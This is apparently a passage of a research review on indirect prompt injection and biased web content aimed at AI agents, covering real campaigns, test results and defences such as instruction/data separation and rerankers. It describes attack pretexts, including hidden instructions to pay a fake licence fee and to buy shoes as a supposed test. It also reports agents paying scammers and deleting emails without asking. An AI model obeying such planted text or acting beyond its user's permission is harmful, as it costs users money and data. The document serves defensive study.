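Unit 42's heading describes this as the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, but Unit 42 writes below it that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer. The page is therefore good evidence only of an attempt.

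Unit 42 found pages with other aims, including a fake betting site that described itself as the only trusted source, a spa site that sought only positive reviews, and a personal site that described its owner to hiring systems as extremely qualified. It doesn't report that any of them worked. Unit 42 classifies 85.2% of the methods used to get past safeguards as social engineering, but it uses that label broadly enough to include a command to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which involves no persuasion.

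### A fake licence fee and a fake cryptocurrency site

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two more campaigns and tests them on 26 models. In the first, a page was disguised as documentation for a software library. Hidden text told agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. A developer's agent trying to fix that error might treat the payment as a routine part of its task, as with the tailored wording in the calendar experiment.

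Zscaler, a security company, tested 26 models in an agent that had a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, in a closed environment without real money. Four models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. If the agent had been required to ask its user before every purchase, the user could have refused.

The second page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text described the site as the verified, authoritative source and included a request for AI systems to rank it first. When Zscaler also gave the models the official site, none accepted the fake. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Having the official site for comparison apparently helped a lot, although Zscaler reports only one verdict per model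 and doesn't say how often it repeated the tests.

Zscaler says its results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but the results come from its own tests, and it doesn't identify a victim. The scammer's cryptocurrency address had received payments, though for larger amounts than the page requested. The page also asked human visitors to pay, so even a payment of the right amount wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler's account doesn't support.

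### How common such instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or about eight pages in every million. Two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions, with these purposes (some had more than one):

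| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of these authors were trying to keep AI systems away, expose them or annoy them. Google similarly thought that the destructive commands in its own scan came mostly from individual website owners running experiments or pranks.

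About 19% of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection used authority or urgency to press the model to comply. These instructions came from only 127 of the 2,042 hosts. The pressure usually reinforced a direct command, and 99% of all the instructions in the collection told the model to abandon its current task. Appealing to authority or urgency was the least effective of the five techniques in Korgul and colleagues' experiment.

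Khodayari and colleagues conclude that attackers usually replace a model's instructions outright instead of using subtle persuasion. But they searched for phrases associated with replacing instructions, so their search, like Google's, can't show what share of manipulative pages rely on persuasion. They acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound.

They also tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. In six cases, a model recognised the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

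This is far below the 25% on the copied websites, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Korgul and colleagues wrote their instructions to divert agents that were browsing a site and could click, while many of the real ones were jokes or warnings to scrapers. Khodayari and colleagues don't break down their results by technique, so it is unclear whether authority or urgency made the real instructions more effective.

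### Pages that claim to be part of a test

None of these studies separately measures instructions that claim to be part of a test or research. Khodayari and colleagues have no category for such claims. The closest technique in Korgul and colleagues' experiment, role-play and storytelling, worked in 20% of runs, but telling a story differs from claiming that someone has authorised a test. The traps in the security exercises misled agents about where the flag was and made no claim about why anyone wanted it.

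Unit 42 reports that some of the instructions it found on real pages were malicious requests disguised as legitimate testing or compliance tasks, but it doesn't say how many. Its clearest example is a page selling running shoes for $45. The page contains hidden instructions for the agent to buy a pair as part of a prototype test, with a warning that the test will fail unless the agent acts immediately.

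The pretexts people used on Claude and Gemini made harmful requests look legitimate, but buying shoes is harmless in itself, so the agent has no reason to refuse on safety grounds. The supposed test instead gives it a reason to hurry and skip asking the user. Unit 42 doesn't report any purchase, and Zscaler doesn't report testing this page. The shoe site is on Zscaler's list of sites linked to the licence-fee scam, so the two companies' reports partly describe the same attacker and aren't independent evidence of a trend.

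Honest authors make such claims too. Unit 42 opens its own article with a note that the examples are educational and that AI agents should not follow them. The note is true, but a scammer could copy it.

Almost all of this evidence therefore concerns persuasion, official-looking notices or false confirmation. The evidence on web pages that claim a test is limited to one documented attempt and a general remark from Unit 42, with no success rate. Korgul and colleagues designed their software so that others can swap in new attacks, so it would be fairly easy to compare these claims directly. Researchers could keep the task, the instruction and the rest of the page the same, and vary only whether the page claims a test, claims an approval or gives no reason.

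## What defences against biased and disguised content achieve

Developers can change how an agent handles manipulative pages, but they can't stop people from publishing them. Current defences protect agents much better against planted instructions, including those with a pretext, than against biased evidence.

### Training and what the test scores measure

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain planted instructions, and rewards it for recognising the instructions and refusing to follow them. Some of the instructions look authoritative or urgent, so this training covers some of the persuasion techniques that Korgul and colleagues tested.

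When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published results for its browser agent. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work, and had 100 attempts in each test environment. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
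| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards, which include better classifiers and better guidance for the model after a classifier detects an attack, made more difference than the choice of model. Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards, so an outside attacker might do better. The company calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

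Scores also depend on the setting. VentureBeat describes results from Claude Opus 4.6's system card, the document in which the developer reports its safety tests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to pass 78.6%, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

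Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder, browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

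All of these tests measure prompt injection. Anthropic's definition of the term covers only malicious instructions, as does the one in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, still uses the term as the heading for this part, according to the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A page that cites an invented trial but gives no instruction falls outside these definitions, so a score near zero doesn't show how a model would handle such a page.

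Attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's test, but in Bi and colleagues' experiment the model endorsed invented brands in 30–52% of the runs in which it saw a planted page about them. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

Training also has to deal with users who lie about their purpose. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those useful to both attackers and defenders) more often than any other model Anthropic compared it with, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds to its products. A model that refuses fewer real defenders will probably also help more impostors, unless it has information beyond the text, such as whether the user has verified access.

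### Classifiers on incoming pages

Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context window. They look for commands to the agent in places such as hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons.

OpenAI is sceptical of relying on this kind of screening, often called "AI firewalling", because it usually misses fully developed social engineering attacks. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers, similarly concludes that defences that work only on the text are efficient but offer no robust guarantee against sophisticated attacks.

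A classifier for biased content would have even less evidence to use, because a trap can be indistinguishable from ordinary persuasive writing, as Franklin and colleagues point out.

Classifiers that detect disguised requests from users involve the same trade-off as trained refusals. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms.

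### Separating instructions from data

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams on the web and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Another approach is therefore to assume that a page may fool the model, and to limit what can happen as a result.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind this approach: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One of their six designs combines a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, with a quarantined model that reads outside text but has no tools.

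In a stricter version, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a computer program before the agent opens any page. The CaMeL system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) works this way. Suppose a user wants the agent to find the quietest vacuum under $200 and add it to the cart:

1. The privileged model writes a program that searches for vacuums, gets the noise level and price of each, picks the quietest one under $200 and adds it to the cart.
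2. The quarantined model reads each page and returns two numbers.
3. Ordinary software stores the numbers under labels such as "noise of vacuum 3". The privileged model can use the labels in its program but never sees the text or the numbers.
4. The program compares the numbers and adds the winner to the cart.

If a seller's page tells the agent to send the user's address to a third party, the quarantined model may be taken in, but it has no way to send anything, and the program has no step that sends an address. A claim that the instruction is approved or part of a test makes no difference, because the protection doesn't depend on the model seeing through it. (Separation doesn't stop a user who gives the agent a false purpose directly, as the spies did with Claude, because the privileged model takes its orders from the user.)

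If the page instead gives a false noise level of 55 decibels, every step works as designed. The quarantined model returns a number, the software stores it under the right label, and the program chooses a loud vacuum. Separation limits the actions a page can cause, but it doesn't check whether the page's claims are true.

Summaries have the same problem. If the program asks for a paragraph about each vacuum, a flattering page can make that paragraph flattering too, and it goes straight to the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in an example where an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

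They also apply their designs to a system that recommends products based on customer reviews. A model reads each review separately and reduces it to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A final step combines the results and picks the top products. An instruction in one review then can't affect how the system reads the others, or discredit a rival product. A dishonest review can still claim every advantage for its product, though an honest, favourable review could do the same.

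This design should also give some protection against bias. If all reviews count equally, one fake among 50 contributes only 2% of the total, however enthusiastic it is. Reducing each review to a tick in a category also keeps its admiring tone out of the final answer. But a seller who writes 30 fake reviews gets 30 votes, so a false consensus would still work.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Someone has to choose the categories in advance and may miss one that matters. A research agent also often decides what to look up next based on what it has just read, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. The 2026 review warns that isolating outside text can severely reduce an agent's usefulness on complex tasks.

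### Confirmation before consequential actions

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for combinations of a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data or following a link. A system called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try something else.

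Asking users to confirm an action helps against disguised instructions if they can see what the action would do. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* describes a test in which a fake email told Claude to delete all messages "for security reasons", and Claude did so without asking for confirmation. Anthropic's safeguards for the pilot required users to confirm high-risk actions, such as publishing or buying something, let them restrict which sites Claude could use, and blocked some categories of site. Together, these safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

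Asking the user to confirm actions does little against a biased recommendation, because the recommendation itself does the harm, without the agent having to send data or follow a link. Asking the user to confirm a purchase, as Chrome's agent does, wouldn't help much either, since the user would be relying on the same recommendation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Frequent requests for confirmation are likely to make this worse.

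### Demoting pages rewritten for AI search

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence against GEO used to manipulate answers. The rewritten pages in its test keep the original facts and contain no instructions, so neither a fact-check nor an injection filter would find anything wrong. Statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing don't distinguish them either, because good pages also have these features.

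Their system, GEO Defender, works in two stages. The first changes the order of the search results. The researchers kept a small existing reranker fixed and trained an add-on to correct its rankings. The size of the correction for a page *d* and a query *q* is:

*r*(*q*, *d*) = log [*p*_new(*d* | *q*) / *p*_old(*d* | *q*)]

Here *p*_old is the page's share of the ranking probability without the add-on, and *p*_new is its share with it. A positive *r* promotes the page and a negative one demotes it. Training pushes *r* for the original version of a page above *r* for the rewritten version, and does the same for a second, unrelated honest page relevant to the query. It also penalises any difference in *r* between the two honest pages, so that their order stays roughly the same.

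The model that writes the answer receives the five highest-ranked pages and a library of advice. Another model compiled this advice by comparing successful answers with answers that had used the rewritten page or ignored too many honest pages. The library describes warning signs, honest pages that can look suspicious, and cases where a piece of advice doesn't apply.

Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 cases and tested it on 616 others, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. These are the average results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

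| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Its influence on the answer (0–100) | Use of honest pages, relative to clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 36.0 | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.0% | 36.6 | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 32.2 | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 3.9 | 94.1% |

The fixed warning seems to have worked partly by making models reluctant to use any source. With GPT-5.5, it reduced use of the rewritten page from 45.5% to 36.4%, but it also reduced use of honest pages from 89.7% to 71.7%. GEO Defender avoided most of this loss, and the average answer-quality score fell by only 0.01. The defence also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers hadn't used to build it.

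The reranker and the written advice each reduced GPT-5.5's use of the rewritten page to about 10%, and together they reduced it to 5.0%. The reranker alone caused almost no loss of honest pages, while the written advice alone cut their use to 78.0%.

These are strong results, but they don't show that the defence restores a fair ranking. On average, a page in a list of ten has a 50% chance of making the top five. A rewritten page that appears in 50.3% of answers may therefore do little better than the original, and Li and colleagues' main results don't report how often the models used the original. At 6.2%, the rewritten page probably does much worse than the original. The defence seems to lower the page's ranking beyond removing the advantage of the rewrite, although the page is still accurate and relevant.

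The reranker may also have learned to recognise a language model's writing style, since the attack methods use models to rewrite pages. Testing it on pages that a model rewrote without trying to gain citations would show whether this happened.

### A prompt clause against questionable listings

Overt manipulation is easier to deter. In the shopping test by Bagga and colleagues, the clause that told models to rank manipulative listings lower also told them to name any that looked questionable. They tested 14 kinds of manipulation on 200 listings, including planted instructions, fake awards, made-up reviews and invented statistics. Generally, the more often a model flagged a kind of manipulation, the lower those listings ranked. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attacks, while DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini flagged fewer.

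The optimiser that turned superlatives into factual prose also revised three other rewriting prompts, two of them manipulative. Across all four prompts and five models, the flag rate fell by an average of 60 percentage points and rank improved by an average of 2.2 places. Bagga and colleagues conclude that with this clause in place, sellers gain rank by improving their content rather than by manipulating the model.

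That conclusion is too generous, because a model that sees only the listing can judge a claim's wording but not its truth. A modest invented trial, like the one in Chu and Hou's experiment, might well pass as careful, factual prose. Volunteers compared 100 rewrites from a non-manipulative prompt with the original listings and gave the rewrites an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness. The main results include no such check for the rewrites designed to avoid flags.

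The main results also include no run without the clause, so it is unclear how much of the loss in rank the clause caused. GPT-5 might have ranked listings full of superlatives lower anyway. Bagga and colleagues describe the clause as a minimal baseline and don't recommend it as a finished defence.

### Checking where a claim comes from

An agent can expose an invented trial only by looking for the trial itself. Telling models to be careful about sources has had mixed results. In SearchGEO, a warning to find independent sources did nothing to stop the citation chain from fooling Gemini 3 Flash.

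Checking whether claims share an origin might work better as a separate step. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 usually identified the shared origin when asked directly, but ignored it when answering the user's question. A developer could have one model trace each claim to its origin and have ordinary software count each origin once, however many pages repeat the claim. This suggestion is based on their result and is untested. It would help against copies of one claim, but less against an attacker who invents three apparently unrelated institutes.

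Franklin and colleagues propose several defences but test none. Anthropic has results for two of them, training on adversarial examples and scanning incoming content, but only against planted instructions. A third is to filter sources by credibility before the agent reads them. Zhang and colleagues tested a crude version of this by blocking platforms with user-written content. Li and colleagues' reranker is related, but it learns from rewrites and doesn't assess credibility. Franklin and colleagues also suggest monitors that suspend an agent when its behaviour changes sharply. These would work better against hijacked actions than against biased recommendations, which look like normal output.

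Other proposals would change the web around the agent. They include a standard for marking content meant for AI, reputation scores for domains based on whether they have hosted malicious content, and mandatory citations that users can check. None of the experiments described so far tests the standard or the scores. A dishonest seller could mark a page as easily as an honest seller could, and a domain score would do little against a single false comment on Reddit. Citations are already common, but they help only if people read the sources.

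Requiring agents to identify themselves to websites could backfire. Franklin and colleagues note that a site could then show agents manipulative content that human visitors never see.

They also want regulators to settle whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the website's owner is liable if a compromised agent commits a financial crime. They would treat a site that deliberately traps agents differently from content that an agent simply misunderstands. For biased wording, that distinction would be as hard to apply as Google's spam policy, because both depend on the author's intent.

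### The cost to honest publishers and users

Any defence against biased content will sometimes penalise honest promotion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 product pages cite fake tests, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 45 dishonest pages and about 48 honest ones.

Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. The reranker may therefore treat a small manufacturer's page like an attacker's if the manufacturer uses the same methods to present its real test results more clearly. The study's figure for the use of honest pages doesn't measure this risk, because it covers only pages that the researchers hadn't rewritten.

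Source checks could also harm small and new publishers the most, because these publishers have little history on which to base a reputation score and few other sites confirm their claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every planted page in SearchGEO, also rejected real software in a follow-up test. Trusting only established sources would add to the advantage that famous brands already have when products are otherwise equal. Bagga and colleagues say their work doesn't establish fairness across sellers.

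Extra checks also make answers slower and more expensive. According to the 2026 review, using additional models to detect attacks increases computing costs. The warning in Bi and colleagues' test made models process about a quarter more text. GEO Defender limits the added computation by using a small reranker and writing the final answer in a single call. Tracing every claim to its origin would take many more searches, which a user might accept for a question about diabetes supplements but not for one about vacuums.
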